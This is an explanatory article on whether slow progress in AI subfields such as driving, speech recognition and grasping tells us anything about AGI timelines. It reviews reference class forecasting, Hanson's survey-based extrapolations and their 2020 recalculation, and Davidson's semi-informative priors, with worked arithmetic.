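# Does slow progress in one AI subfield tell us anything about risk timelines?

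## What is the argument from a slow subfield to a late AGI?

People who make the argument from a slow subfield point to a branch of AI research that has taken far longer than its pioneers expected, and conclude that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do everything people do, must be further off still. Their usual example today is driving. A teenager learns to drive in a few months, yet after decades of work on self-driving cars, driverless taxis still serve only some cities. They reason that if AGI were near, engineers would have solved so narrow a task long ago. Older examples are speech recognition and machine translation, which both came into everyday use decades after the first confident demonstrations.

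A subfield here is a branch of AI research centred on one task or family of tasks, such as speech recognition or robotic grasping. AGI is AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person, at no greater cost. An AI timeline is a probability distribution over when AI reaches a stated level of capability, such as a 10% chance by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2045. A risk timeline is a distribution over when AI becomes able to cause a stated kind of severe harm. It can differ from the AGI timeline, because a system might learn to break into a power grid's computers while it still drives badly.

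AGI forecasts depend a good deal on how the target is worded. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review, compares two answers from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median respondent expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2047, but did not expect the full automation of labour until 2116. Full automation also requires deployment, the spread of a working capability into ordinary use. Someone who cites the scarcity of robotaxis as evidence about AGI may likewise be confusing deployment with capability.

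### The outside view and the inside view

Much of the argument's appeal comes from research on why people misjudge their own plans. *Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977), a report for the American defence research agency, distinguishes singular information, which is about the case at hand, from distributional information, which is about how similar cases turned out. For a new novel, the author, style and plot are singular information, and the number of copies novels usually sell is distributional. People rely on singular information even when they have little of it, so writers, scientists and engineers keep underestimating how long their projects will take. Kahneman and Tversky recommended an "external approach", in which the forecaster asks how long such projects usually last and ignores the particular ways this one might go wrong.

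In *Beware the 'inside view'*, Kahneman describes a team he assembled in the 1970s to write a school textbook on decision making. After about a year, he asked each member how long the rest would take, and the guesses clustered around two years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert how comparable teams had fared from the same stage. The expert said about 40% had never finished, and could think of none that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later. Kahneman calls the accuracy of the forecast based on comparable teams a fluke, and argues for the method on general grounds instead.

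The names "inside view" and "outside view" came later. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, traced over-optimistic forecasts to an "inside view" that anchors predictions on plans and scenarios. In McKinsey's *How to take the 'outside view'*, Lovallo recalls that he and Kahneman coined both terms at about that time, though Kahneman also credits Tversky. An inside-view forecast is based on the details of the case itself, while an outside-view forecast is based on how similar past cases, called the reference class, turned out.

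### Three arguments under one name

The question about robotaxis can express any of three arguments. They rest on different premises, and evidence that damages one may leave another standing.

The extrapolation argument works from measured distance:

1. Researchers in a subfield have covered some fraction of the distance to human level in a known number of years.
2. They will cover the rest at the same pace.
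3. The subfields in the sample are typical of what AGI requires.
4. So AGI is as far away as the remaining distance divided by the pace.

If a subfield has covered a fraction *f* of the distance in *T* years and its pace stays constant, the time remaining is *T*(1 − *f*)/*f*. A subfield that is a quarter of the way there after 20 years would need another 60. The economist Robin Hanson built a forecast this way by asking researchers how far their own subfields had come. The result depends heavily on the assumption of a constant pace. If the pace instead doubled at the start of each coming decade, the subfield would cover another 25% of the distance in the first decade and 50% in the second, so it would finish in 20 years rather than 60. The record of the first quarter neither rules out such a speed-up nor guarantees one. A subfield can also slow down when it reaches the hard part of its problem.

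The analogy argument works from past forecasting errors:

1. Earlier AI goals arrived much later than researchers predicted.
2. Present forecasts of AGI resemble those predictions in the respects that made them wrong.
3. So AGI will probably arrive much later than present forecasts suggest.

If researchers expected to reach earlier goals in ten years and took forty, the argument goes, then their forecast of AGI in ten years should be corrected to forty. Kahneman and Tversky made a similar point when they noticed that development projects in different technologies are hard to compare by cost but easier to compare by the percentage by which they overran. Likewise, people building a speech recogniser and people building a general intelligence may be about equally optimistic, even though the two systems are very different.

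The argument then depends on the second premise, that today's case resembles the earlier ones. Critics can say that today's forecasters extrapolate from measured trends while their predecessors relied on hunches, or that a learning system that improves at many tasks at once differs from a program written for one task. Defenders can reply that every generation had reasons to think its own case special. The first premise is also open to question, because it has to describe all the earlier goals, and a list of famous delays leaves out the tasks that AI mastered sooner than doubters expected, including several language tasks.

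The inclusion argument works from the definition of AGI:

1. AGI must be able to do virtually every cognitive task that people do.
2. Driving, or some other slow task, is one of them.
3. So AGI cannot arrive before AI can do that task.
4. AI will not be able to do that task before a certain date.
5. So AGI will not arrive before that date.

The first three steps are close to true by definition if AGI is defined strictly. RAND's review defines AGI mainly as systems able to perform *most* economically valuable work at or above human level, and such systems could exist even if a subfield or two were never solved. Under the strict definition, the argument depends on step 4. A forecaster who sets the date by projecting the subfield's past pace assumes that the subfield will keep advancing on its own. But a general system built for other purposes might solve the slow task late and suddenly, in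 which case the subfield's earlier slowness would not have determined the date. The inclusion argument also considers only capability. If cars can drive as well as people but regulators or costs keep them off the road, step 3 places no further limit on AGI.

### One case, many classes

The analogy argument requires the forecaster to put AGI in a class, but any case belongs to many classes, and different classes lead to different forecasts. Philosophers have long studied this problem.

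Suppose a traveller wants to know whether her flight will be late. The airline runs 20% of its flights late, but the figure is 35% for all flights on her route and 50% for all flights leaving her airport on a Friday evening. Her flight belongs to all three groups, so she does not know which figure to use, even though all three are correct. She could look only at that airline's Friday evening flights on that route, but if there have been only four, the percentage means little.

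*The reference class problem is your problem too* (Hájek, 2007) describes the problem of assigning a probability to something when that probability can change with how we classify it. Philosophers had usually treated this as a defect of frequentism, the theory that a probability is a relative frequency in some class of events. Hájek argues that versions of the rival theories have the same problem, including subjectivism, which treats a probability as a person's degree of belief. So a forecaster still faces the problem even if his 20% is only an opinion.

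Kahneman and Tversky knew that choosing a reference class involves a compromise. To forecast a new book's sales, one could use books by the same author, books on the same topic, or all hardcover novels. The widest class has the most data but may be too mixed for a meaningful comparison, while the author's own books are the closest match but may be too few to show the range of possible outcomes. This problem didn't arise in the textbook episode, where the right class was "pretty obvious", as Kahneman says in an interview excerpted in Conversable Economist's *Reference class forecasting* (2023).

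Their arithmetic shows how much the choice can matter. They correct a forecaster's own estimate by pulling it toward the class average:

corrected estimate = class average + *r* × (own estimate − class average)

*r* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well such estimates have predicted outcomes. If an editor can tell which of two manuscripts will sell better 80% of the time, *r* is roughly 2 × 0.8 − 1, or 0.6. If she expects a book to sell 12,000 copies and books in its class average 4,000, the corrected estimate is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800.

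If she chooses another class, one that averages 7,000, the corrected estimate becomes 10,000, a difference of 1,200 copies. If her judgement is poor and *r* is only 0.1, the two classes give 4,800 and 7,500, a difference of 2,700. The worse a forecaster's judgement, the stronger the advice to distrust her own model and consult a reference class, and the more the answer depends on which class she chooses. Forecasts of AGI are an extreme case, because nobody has a record of predicting the arrival of AGIs from which to estimate *r*.

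*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025) argues that someone who predicts many individual probabilities at once can reduce the problem with purely statistical tools, though these tools still cannot solve it for a single individual. An airline can use such tools, but they don't help a forecaster of AGI, who has only one event to predict.

Sources disagree about whether a suitable reference class exists at all. Kahneman and Tversky listed some forecasts as "essentially unique", with little or no distributional information, such as the date at which researchers would find an effective cure for leukaemia. The date of AGI is the same kind of question. An article for company strategists in McKinsey Quarterly argues that one can find a reference class even for a ground-breaking innovation. Its example is the music company EMI, which invested heavily in the CT scanner in the 1970s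 on the basis of an inside view. The two positions are fairly close, since EMI could compare its venture with other companies' launches even if nobody had launched that machine before. An argument by analogy about AGI has to make the same kind of shift, from comparing technologies to comparing the people who forecast them.

### The quarrel over the term

AI forecasters eagerly adopted the outside view and soon disagreed about what counted as one. As early as 2005, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky objected on a futurist mailing list that selecting analogies to support an argument "is a whole different ballgame". He wrote in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* that with a real outside view, you can look up what happened the last dozen times someone tried much the same thing.

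He set out the complaint in full in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010). The evidence for the outside view came from cases like homework. Japanese students who expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline finished one day before it, and said, when asked, that one day was their usual margin. Such data are like many balls from one barrel, and the next ball will probably resemble the others. Yudkowsky then gave three classes that people had proposed for AI that improves itself:

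- A contributor to the forum LessWrong classed belief in it with earlier beliefs in the coming of a new world, which had (he said) never once come true.
- Hanson classed it with the great accelerations in growth, such as farming and industry, and extrapolated to a next phase in which the doubling time would be one to two weeks.
- Yudkowsky's own candidate, if he had to play, was the origin of life and the advent of human design, which would make any forecast of continuity look hopelessly timid.

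Yudkowsky called this game "reference class tennis" and declined to play it, preferring weak and vague predictions from causal reasoning. Hanson replied that he had never tried to end the discussion, and that the real issue was how well grounded each side's abstractions were. Yudkowsky granted that Hanson usually didn't try to end discussions, but stood by his criticism of the post in question. Both had a point. Hanson was right that categories should be shown to work on familiar cases before anyone applies them to remote events, but that doesn't show which of the familiar categories AGI falls under.

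The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo thought the term "outside view" was doing more harm than good. His post *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021) lists what people meant by it in conversation, including reference classes, extrapolated trends, deference to expert surveys, suspicion of anything that sounds like science fiction, and intuition presented as a prior. Ajeya Cotra's well-known model of AI timelines appears both on this list and on his list of inside views. He guessed that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class, and he wanted people to drop both terms and name the method they were using. Some readers defended the distinction. One said that people misuse "truth" and "capitalism" too, and another said that the two lists do separate reasoning based on patterns from reasoning based on mechanisms.

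Kokotajlo's vocabulary helps distinguish these arguments, whether or not one keeps the term "outside view". The extrapolation argument is a trend extrapolation in his sense. The analogy argument is an analogy, which he describes as a reference class with lower standards, and it rests on three or four well-known delays that are loosely alike. The inclusion argument combines a deduction from a definition with a forecast for one subfield. None of them closely resembles the experiments on homework, and calling them outside views doesn't give them the authority of those experiments.

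The best answer to reference class tennis is to use several classes. Muehlhauser (2013), in *Model Combination and Adjustment*, recommends weighting each class by relevance, combining the results, and then adjusting for anything specific one knows about the case. He also suggests saying "an outside view" instead of "the outside view", to make clear that one has chosen a reference class. Tom Davidson's report on AI timelines takes a similar approach, giving figures for each of four reference classes.

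Muehlhauser thinks a well-informed inside view is sometimes a better guide than an outside view, and he gives the speed of computer chips as an example. Clock speeds had risen for decades through several changes of technology, so an outside view would have predicted further increases, but speeds stalled around 2004 for physical reasons that engineers understood. However, a researcher who checked the industry's own forecasts reported in the comments that the industry had identified the obstacles in good time but kept publishing over-optimistic speed targets until 2005, so understanding the mechanism had not made engineers confident enough to forecast the stall.

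A forecaster who combines reference classes must choose their weights by judgement, and Kokotajlo distrusts this step most. He objects to mixing outside and inside views in proportions chosen by intuition, and denies that forecasting tournaments ever supported the practice. Still, a forecaster who writes down four classes and their weights gives critics specific choices to dispute, which the robotaxi question alone does not.

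## What date do you get by extrapolating progress subfield by subfield?

Robin Hanson made the fullest version of the extrapolation argument, and concluded that AGI, which he calls human-level AI, is at least a century away and perhaps many centuries. He had done AI research from 1985 to 1993, at Lockheed and then at NASA, and in 2012 he returned to a conference on probability methods in AI. In *AI Progress Estimate*, he says the most impressive demonstration there was a program that wrote sentences describing short videos. Human judges rated 27% of its sentences as true and 8% as describing something important in the video. Hanson thought this was a good result for such a hard problem.

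Hanson then asked what share of the distance from the abilities of 1992 to human ability his old field had covered in twenty years. He guessed 5–10% for probability methods, with no noticeable acceleration, and a few others at the conference who had twenty years in the field roughly agreed. Over the next five years he put the same question to researchers he met at conferences, talks and private workshops. The first four columns below come from the *Hanson AI Expert Survey* by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI timelines. The last column applies the formula for the extrapolation argument, *T*(1 − *f*)/*f*.

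| Subfield | Who answered, and when | Share covered in 20 years | Pace | Years left at a constant pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability methods | Hanson and others, 2012 | 5–10% | steady | 180–380 |
| Analogical reasoning | Melanie Mitchell, 2012 | 5% | steady | 380 |
| Knowledge representation | Murray Shanahan, 2012 | 10% | steady | 180 |
| Computer-assisted training | Wendy Hall, 2013 | under 1% | no answer | over 1,980 |
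| Natural language processing | Claire Cardie, 2013 | 20% | no answer | 80 |
| Constraint satisfaction | Boi Faltings, 2013 | past human level | no answer | 0 |
| Robotic grasping | Aaron Dollar, 2014 | under 1% | faster | over 1,980 |
| Early human vision | Timothy Meese, 2014 | 5% | slower | 380 |
| Constraint reasoning | Francesca Rossi, 2015 | 10% | slower | 180 |
| No particular subfield | Margaret Boden, 2015 | 5% | no answer | 380 |
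| Big data analysis | David Kelley, 2015 | 5% | faster | 380 |
| Language | Henry Kautz, 2016 | 10% | faster | 180 |
| Constraint satisfaction | Henry Kautz, 2016 | past human level | no answer | 0 |
| Robotics | Jeff Legault, 2016 | 5% | faster | 380 |
| Human-understandable explanation | Thore Husfeldt, 2017 | under 0.5% | no answer | over 3,980 |

A subfield that covers 5% of the distance to human-level ability in 20 years would need 400 years in total at that pace, leaving 380 to go. At 10%, it would need 200 years, leaving 180. Hanson suspected that 5–10% was typical, and his "at least a century" is a cautious reading of those figures.

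Hanson asked people about their field as its researchers had conceived it twenty years earlier. This removes the bias that comes from defining a field in hindsight by what has worked. For example, Peter Norvig of Google told Hanson that machines had far surpassed people at finding every page relevant to a query. A survey of people in "web search" would therefore show great progress, but few researchers in 1992 would have listed web search as a field. The rule does not correct for Hanson's choice of people. He asked about fifteen researchers he happened to meet, one of whom (Meese) studies human vision.

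### The recalculation from 2020

In 2016 AI Impacts asked machine learning researchers a similar question, as part of the survey described in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017). Respondents named their area and how many years they had worked in it. They then estimated what fraction of the gap between software and human performance at the area's tasks had closed since they began.

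In *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (2020), AI Impacts turned both sets of answers into dates. It divided the years each person had worked by the fraction covered, then subtracted those years and the years between the answer and 2020. Mitchell's answer of 5% in 20 years, given in 2012, becomes 400 − 20 − 8 = 372 years from 2020, which is also the median for Hanson's whole group.

| Whose answers | People | Median years from 2020 | Date |
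|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson's respondents | about 15 | 372 | 2392 |
| 2016 survey, everyone | 107 | 36 | 2056 |
| 20 or more years in the subfield | 8 | 142 | 2162 |
| 10 or more years | 38 | 86 | 2106 |
| Under 10 years | 69 | 24 | 2044 |
| Narrow subfields | 70 | 44 | 2064 |
| Machine learning as a whole | 69 | 32 | 2052 |

The counts in the last two rows add up to more than 107, so either one is wrong or the groups overlap.

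The two surveys differ by a factor of ten. In an email to AI Impacts, Hanson suggested this was because he had questioned only people with at least twenty years in their field. When AI Impacts applied the same filter to its own data, the median rose from 36 years to 142. That closes part of the gap, but the filtered median is based on eight people and could easily have been very different.

Veterans would give longer estimates than newcomers if progress had sped up, even if both described it accurately. Suppose a subfield covered 10% of the distance in fifteen years and another 20% in the next five. A researcher who was there throughout reports 30% in 20 years, which implies 47 more years. A colleague who arrived for the last five years, when 90% of the distance remained, reports covering 20/90 of it, or 22%, which implies about 18 more.

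AI Impacts also considered the explanation that newcomers overrate the progress they have just seen. Hanson makes a similar argument in AI Impacts' 2019 interview, *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. He argues that someone who has worked on hard problems for twenty years knows all the obstacles that remain. They can look at AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, and list the simplifications that made Go easier than most tasks.

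### The constant pace

All these dates assume that each subfield will keep progressing at the average speed its researchers have seen so far. But in the 2016 survey, 67% of respondents said that progress in their subfield was accelerating, as did four of the nine people who answered Hanson on this point.

Everyone who reported a steady pace to Hanson did so in 2012. Four people later reported a speed-up, and three of them said when it began. Kelley said two or three years before July 2015, and Kautz and Legault each said about five years before 2016. Those dates fall between 2011 and 2013, around the time neural networks trained on large datasets began to replace older methods. Hanson's first respondents answered just as the change was starting, and could hardly have noticed it.

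Hanson expects a steady pace because, as he says in the 2019 interview, most innovation consists of many small improvements and a few larger ones. He cites records of the best locomotive at each date since about 1800, where the largest jumps make up a small part of the total gain. He also says that citations to research papers follow much the same pattern in every field. AI has had booms before, each with striking demonstrations, and AlphaGo looked to him like a jump of the usual size. But he grants that past experience stops being relevant "if the regime would change", meaning the kinds of problems, tools, people and incentives.

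Even without any change of regime, a steadily rising pace shortens the forecast drastically. If the pace doubles every *D* years, and did so during the *T* years already observed, the time remaining is:

*D* × log₂(1 + ((1 − *f*)/*f*) × (1 − 2^(−*T*/*D*)))

| Share covered in 20 years | Constant pace | Pace doubles every 24 years | Pace doubles every 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 180 years | 55 | 30 |
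| 5% | 380 years | 77 | 39 |
| 1% | 1,980 years | 131 | 62 |

The 24-year column uses a figure from Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias. In *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, he holds that the rate of innovation is roughly proportional to the size of the world economy, which has doubled about every 24 years since 1980. If that rule applies to AI subfields, a 5% answer means 77 years instead of 380. Hanson could reply that the economy was also growing between 1992 and 2012, when his first respondents saw no acceleration, so AI problems may have become harder as fast as the resources grew. That is a reasonable defence of the 2012 answers, but a much weaker defence of the later ones.

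The table also shows that the exact percentage matters much less if the pace of progress is growing. At a constant pace, an answer of 1% implies a wait over five times as long as an answer of 5%. If the pace doubles every ten years, the wait is about one and a half times as long.

### Which subfield sets the date?

As a simplification, AI Impacts assumed that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level. It noted that people might recognise AGI when only a few subfields had reached that level, and that some subfields AGI needs might not exist yet. If AGI requires even the slowest subfield to reach human level, Husfeldt's answer implies a wait of almost 4,000 years. The fastest unfinished subfield in Hanson's list, Cardie's, implies 80 years.

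With so few people, even the median is unstable. Hanson's list has a cluster of answers at 5% and another at 10%, and the median falls in the 5% cluster. If two of the people who answered 5% had said 10%, the median would have dropped from 372 years to about 175.

In the 2016 answers, people who answered for machine learning as a whole implied a wait twelve years shorter than people who answered for a single branch. This is puzzling, because if the whole field reaches human level, then presumably so does each branch, so the whole should take at least as long as a typical branch. Hanson draws on a finding from psychology that people thinking about something abstract and distant neglect details they would see up close. He uses it to explain why researchers give AGI forty or fifty years when asked directly for a date, and he trusts their reports on their own subfields more. The twelve-year gap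 fits his account, but it is small next to the gap between newcomers and veterans, so abstraction can explain only a little of the disagreement.

AI Impacts wanted to estimate the time remaining only in subfields that had not yet reached human level, so it left out the four answers, out of 111 in its own survey, that put progress at 100% or more. Including them as zero years would change the median only slightly, because it would move just two places in the ordered list. Hanson's median also changes little, from 372 years with the two answers on constraint satisfaction to 374 without them.

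The omission matters more for inferences about pace. The finished subfields are the ones that went quickly, so leaving them out makes AI research look slower than it has been. Each finished subfield also drops out of the next survey, so the remaining ones will always look slow. Leaving out finished subfields is correct for estimating when the last necessary subfield will finish, but they belong in a sample meant to show how fast AI subfields generally advance.

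### What is the distance made of?

The percentage of the way to human level depends on the scale, and nobody gave the respondents one. Researchers measure progress both in percentage points and in halvings of the error rate. Suppose a speech recogniser gets half of all words wrong and, twenty years later, a quarter, while people get 5% wrong. In percentage points, it has covered 25 of the 45 points, or 56%, and needs 16 more years at the same rate. In halvings, it has done one of the 3.3 it needs, or 30%, and has 46 years to go.

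Some respondents seem to have had different scales in mind. Faltings and Kautz said that machines had passed human level at constraint satisfaction (finding values that meet a set of conditions, as in making a timetable) twenty years earlier. Rossi, an expert in the closely related area of constraint reasoning, said 10%. For language, Cardie said 20% in 2013 and Kautz said 10% three years later, although he thought progress had sped up.

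A commenter on Hanson's Overcoming Bias post made a related objection. Hanson thinks the mind is a very large collection of tricks, and if they are about equally hard to find, a researcher can sensibly estimate that we have found 5% of them. If intelligence depends on a few deep laws, as Yudkowsky believed, such an estimate is much less informative, because one discovery might be most of what is missing. So the survey's answers are informative only if Hanson's theory of intelligence is roughly right, and critics of his forecast often reject that theory too.

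Better measurement has not removed the difficulty. GDPval is an OpenAI benchmark of realistic tasks from many American occupations, built with help from hundreds of experts. In *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, praises GDPval but still considers benchmarks a fundamentally flawed way to anticipate when AI will be able to do people's jobs. If a careful set of job tasks cannot show how much of a job is left to automate, a researcher's impression over twenty years is a weak guide to how much of a subfield is left.

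### Checking the answers in 2026

The extrapolations run for centuries, but they also imply how far each subfield should have come by 2026. At a constant pace, analogical reasoning should have covered about 8.5% of the distance, language 33% on Cardie's estimate or 15% on Kautz's, and robotic grasping less than 2%.

These figures are far too low for language. In 2014 Norvig said that AI still had far to go on answering deeper questions, as opposed to finding a page that contains the answer. Language models now answer such questions routinely, write essays and complete software tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day. They also describe videos in detail, whereas in 2012 Hanson was impressed that 27% of a system's sentences were true. Some abilities lag behind. The 80,000 Hours podcast episode *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* treats AI's continuing trouble with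 running a business as evidence alongside an OpenAI breakthrough in mathematics. But running a business takes much more than language, and it is hard to see how language itself could have covered only a third of the distance, let alone 15%.

The best-known test of analogical reasoning is ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. Scores rose from under 10% to over 90% in less than two years, according to *Futures of Intelligence* (2026), a bulletin on AI forecasts. These puzzles test only a small part of analogical reasoning, which also includes seeing that a legal case resembles a precedent. Still, the rise is hard to reconcile with progress of a quarter of a percentage point a year. People who tried to update Hanson's figures along the way also underestimated progress. One commenter on his post cited two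 advances in neural networks and guessed that they had moved analogical reasoning forward by less than 15%.

Dollar's estimate for grasping has held up better. Warehouse robots now pick many kinds of packaged goods out of bins, and laboratory robots fold laundry, so "under 2%" is probably too low. One of Hanson's readers thought 1% implausible from the start. But robots still fall well short of a person who can reach into a bag of unfamiliar objects and pull out the keys. Dollar had also noticed an acceleration, so even in this subfield the forecaster's assumption of a constant pace contradicted the expert's report.

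The errors on language and analogy match a wider pattern. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters, people with the best records in predicting world events, were among those who had underestimated it most. AI researchers did better but still underestimated it, as did Todd, who had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. Only the leaders of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic, and only slightly. Eighteen months can't settle a forecast that runs for centuries, and Hanson would say that every boom looks like this to the people living through it. But in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander observes that in many domains AI went from worse than a child to expert level within a few years. If that is typical,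 a subfield can spend decades at what its researchers call 5% and then cover most of the rest very quickly, which an average over the past twenty years would not show.

### What Hanson says now

Hanson has kept to long timelines, though shorter than his survey's arithmetic implies. In the interview *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, from the period when GPT-3 and DALL-E were in the news, he gave a median date of about 2150 for human-level AI, some 240 years sooner than the 2392 that AI Impacts derived from his respondents. He said that he had wide uncertainty but was "pretty sure" it would not come in the next thirty years, and offered to bet on it. In a post on innovation from around 2023, he predicted that world population would peak in about thirty years and then fall, and that innovation would stall with it, leaving perhaps sixty to ninety more years' worth at the present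 rate of growth. Reaching human-level AI before innovation stalls would be "quite a challenge", he wrote. Both statements predate the results of 2025 and 2026.

In the interview he used a different measure, which doesn't require estimating how far AI still has to go. He looks at how the world economy divides its payments. By far the most goes to human workers, much less to machines in general, less again to computers, and least to AI. He thinks it will be time to worry about AI displacing people when AI's share becomes large, and at the time of the interview it was tiny and rising very slowly. In 2026 the share is still small, but it is no longer rising slowly. The first piece of evidence in the 80,000 Hours episode is an explosion in AI companies' revenue.

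## Which other reference classes did forecasters choose, and how did they do?

Hanson's forecast requires knowing how much of the distance to human level a subfield has covered, which nobody has a good way to measure. Tom Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021) gives a forecast that doesn't require this. Davidson worked for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, where his colleague Ajeya Cotra was already forecasting from the details of AI research. He wanted a second estimate that ignored those details and relied on how long comparable projects had taken.

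Davidson imagines a forecaster who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop that most people treat as the start of AI research. Once a year she learns how many people work on AI, how much computation they use, and whether anyone has built AGI. She hears nothing else, so she doesn't know that speech recognition took decades or that a program has beaten the best Go players. Davidson asks what probability she could reasonably give, at the start of 2021, to AGI being built by a given year. Someone who does know about AI can then raise or lower that figure.

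Davidson therefore left out progress in subfields on purpose. His results can't confirm or refute the argument from robotaxis, but they give a forecaster a starting point for weighing it.

### Sixty-four years without AGI

Davidson began with a rule that Pierre-Simon Laplace devised for a puzzle about sunrises. Suppose an observer knows only that the sun has risen on each of *N* days. Laplace assumed that the sun has a fixed chance of rising each day, and that the observer at first considers every value of this chance equally likely. The probability of another sunrise is then (*N* + 1)/(*N* + 2), as if the observer had also seen one more day with a sunrise and one without.

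To apply the rule to AGI, treat each year as a trial that either produces AGI or fails. Researchers had failed for 64 years by the end of 2020, so the chance that they would fail again in 2021 was 65/66. If they did, the chance of failure in 2022 was 66/67, and so on. The chance of failure in all 16 years to the end of 2036 is:

65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81 ≈ 0.80

Each denominator cancels the next numerator, which leaves only the 65 and the 81. The chance of AGI by 2036 is the remaining 20%.

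Davidson thinks this is too high, because the same rule would have given the Dartmouth researchers a 50% chance of AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten. The answer also depends on the length of a trial. Using months instead of years raises the chance of success in the first year from 50% to 92%. He compares the rule to guessing that a building that has stood for a month will stand for about another month. The rule leaves out what people already know, such as that buildings last for decades.

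Davidson's remedy is to let the forecaster know a little. He replaces Laplace's 50% with a first-trial probability of 1/*m*, which he chooses by looking at how long other ambitious projects took. He calls the result a semi-informative prior, a prior being the probability that someone holds before looking at the detailed evidence. After *N* failures, the chance of success in the next trial is 1/(*N* + *m*), and the same cancelling gives the chance of success within the next *n* trials:

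*n* / (*n* + *N* + *m* − 1)

With Laplace's *m* of 2, the probability is 16/81, or about 20%, as before. With Davidson's preferred first-trial probability of 1/300, it is 16/(16 + 64 + 299) = 16/379, or about 4%.

Another setting, the number of virtual successes, controls how quickly failures lower the estimated chance of success. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) gives an example in which the chance starts at 1/100 and researchers then fail 100 times. The chance falls to 1/200 with one virtual success, but only to 1/110 with ten. Davidson mostly uses one. With one virtual success, a first-trial probability of 1/300 gives roughly even odds of AGI within the first 300 years of research.

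The formula also shows how much the long record of failure should count. The table gives its results for a forecaster at the start, in 1956, and for the same forecaster at the end of 2020.

| First-trial probability | Chance within 16 years, seen from 1956 | Chance within 16 years, after 64 failures | Chance by 2100, after 64 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 94% | 20% | 55% |
| 1/100 | 14% | 9% | 33% |
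| 1/300 | 5% | 4% | 18% |
| 1/1000 | 1.6% | 1.5% | 7% |

A forecaster who uses Laplace's rule expects AGI almost at once, so 64 failures sharply lower her estimate. The same failures lower the estimate by less than a fifth for a forecaster who starts at 1/300, because she already expected to wait for centuries.

From calculations like these, Davidson concludes that seven decades without AGI make it hard to justify a probability of AGI by 2036 above about 15%, but don't by themselves justify one below about 5%. Anyone who goes lower must either have thought AGI extremely hard before research began or have evidence about present-day AI that the isolated forecaster lacks.

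These low near-term figures come with a very long tail. At 1/300, the forecaster does not reach even odds of AGI until 2383, nine years before the date AI Impacts derived from Hanson's respondents. The dates are close by coincidence, but both calculations give a future year of research no more weight than a past one.

### Where the 1/300 comes from

Davidson took his first-trial probability from four reference classes. He included some that make AGI look likely and some that make it look unlikely, to avoid depending on one favourite. His *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, which summarises the longer work, describes the classes' weights in words.

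| Reference class | AGI by 2036 | AGI by 2100 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | at least 1% | at least 7% | most |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | at most 9% | at most 33% | some |
| Other exciting technologies now in development | at most 9% | at most 33% | little |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | 6% | 25% | least |

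The case for using ambitious scientific goals as a reference class is that researchers have often reached them within decades. Physicists did not know of the strong nuclear force in 1930, yet engineers built an atom bomb by 1945 and a nuclear power plant by 1951. Nobody had managed sustained, controlled flight in an aeroplane before 1900, and by 1969 people had walked on the moon. Davidson would give such a goal a 5% to 50% chance of success in its first 50 years, which corresponds to a first-trial probability of about 1/1000 to 1/50. He admits that he selected the examples, and they include no goals that scientists pursued and missed, so they have the same weakness as a list of famous AI delays.

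Transformative technologies are much rarer. Davidson counts two in about 10,000 years, the Neolithic Revolution (the start of farming) and the Industrial Revolution, which averages to a chance of 1/5,000 per year. He assumes that the chance in any year is proportional to how much technology improves that year. Because technology now improves far faster than it did in ancient times, this assumption raises the chance in 1957 to between 1/130 and 1/40. AGI is only one of the technologies that might transform society, so its own chance should be no higher, and Davidson sets a ceiling of 1/100. Counting four transformations instead of two would double the estimates.

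Davidson includes other exciting technologies as a consistency check. If the ambition of AI researchers is a reason to expect AGI, then the ambition of other fields is a reason to expect them to reach their goals too. A forecaster who applied this reasoning to every field might predict far more breakthroughs than recent decades have produced. This limits the probability the forecaster can assign to any one breakthrough, though Davidson distrusts the assumptions needed to put a number on that limit.

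Mathematical conjectures are a relevant reference class only if AGI depends on one deep insight. Davidson used AI Impacts' analysis of how long mathematicians took to settle notable conjectures, but he doubts that settling a conjecture is much like building AGI.

The results from these four classes can't be averaged into one forecast, because the scientific goals give a floor, the transformative and exciting technologies give ceilings, and only the conjectures give a single figure. Davidson settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with his 1/300 close to the middle on a logarithmic scale. Moving from the bottom of that range to the top raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 1.5% to 9%, a much larger change than the 64 failures make to any forecast within the range.

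### Counting effort instead of years

A calendar year is a poor unit of research when the number of researchers keeps growing, so Davidson redefined a trial as a 4% increase in the number of researchers, which is about how much scientific fields typically grow in a year. Estimates of AI's growth rate in his sources ranged from 3% to 21% a year. He preferred 11%, the average growth in the number of AI papers over twenty years, which makes 2.75 trials a year. If the field had grown at that rate since 1956, there would have been 176 failed trials by 2020, with 44 more to come by 2036. The formula then gives 44/(44 + 176 + 299), or 8.5%, close to Davidson's central estimate of 8% on this definition.

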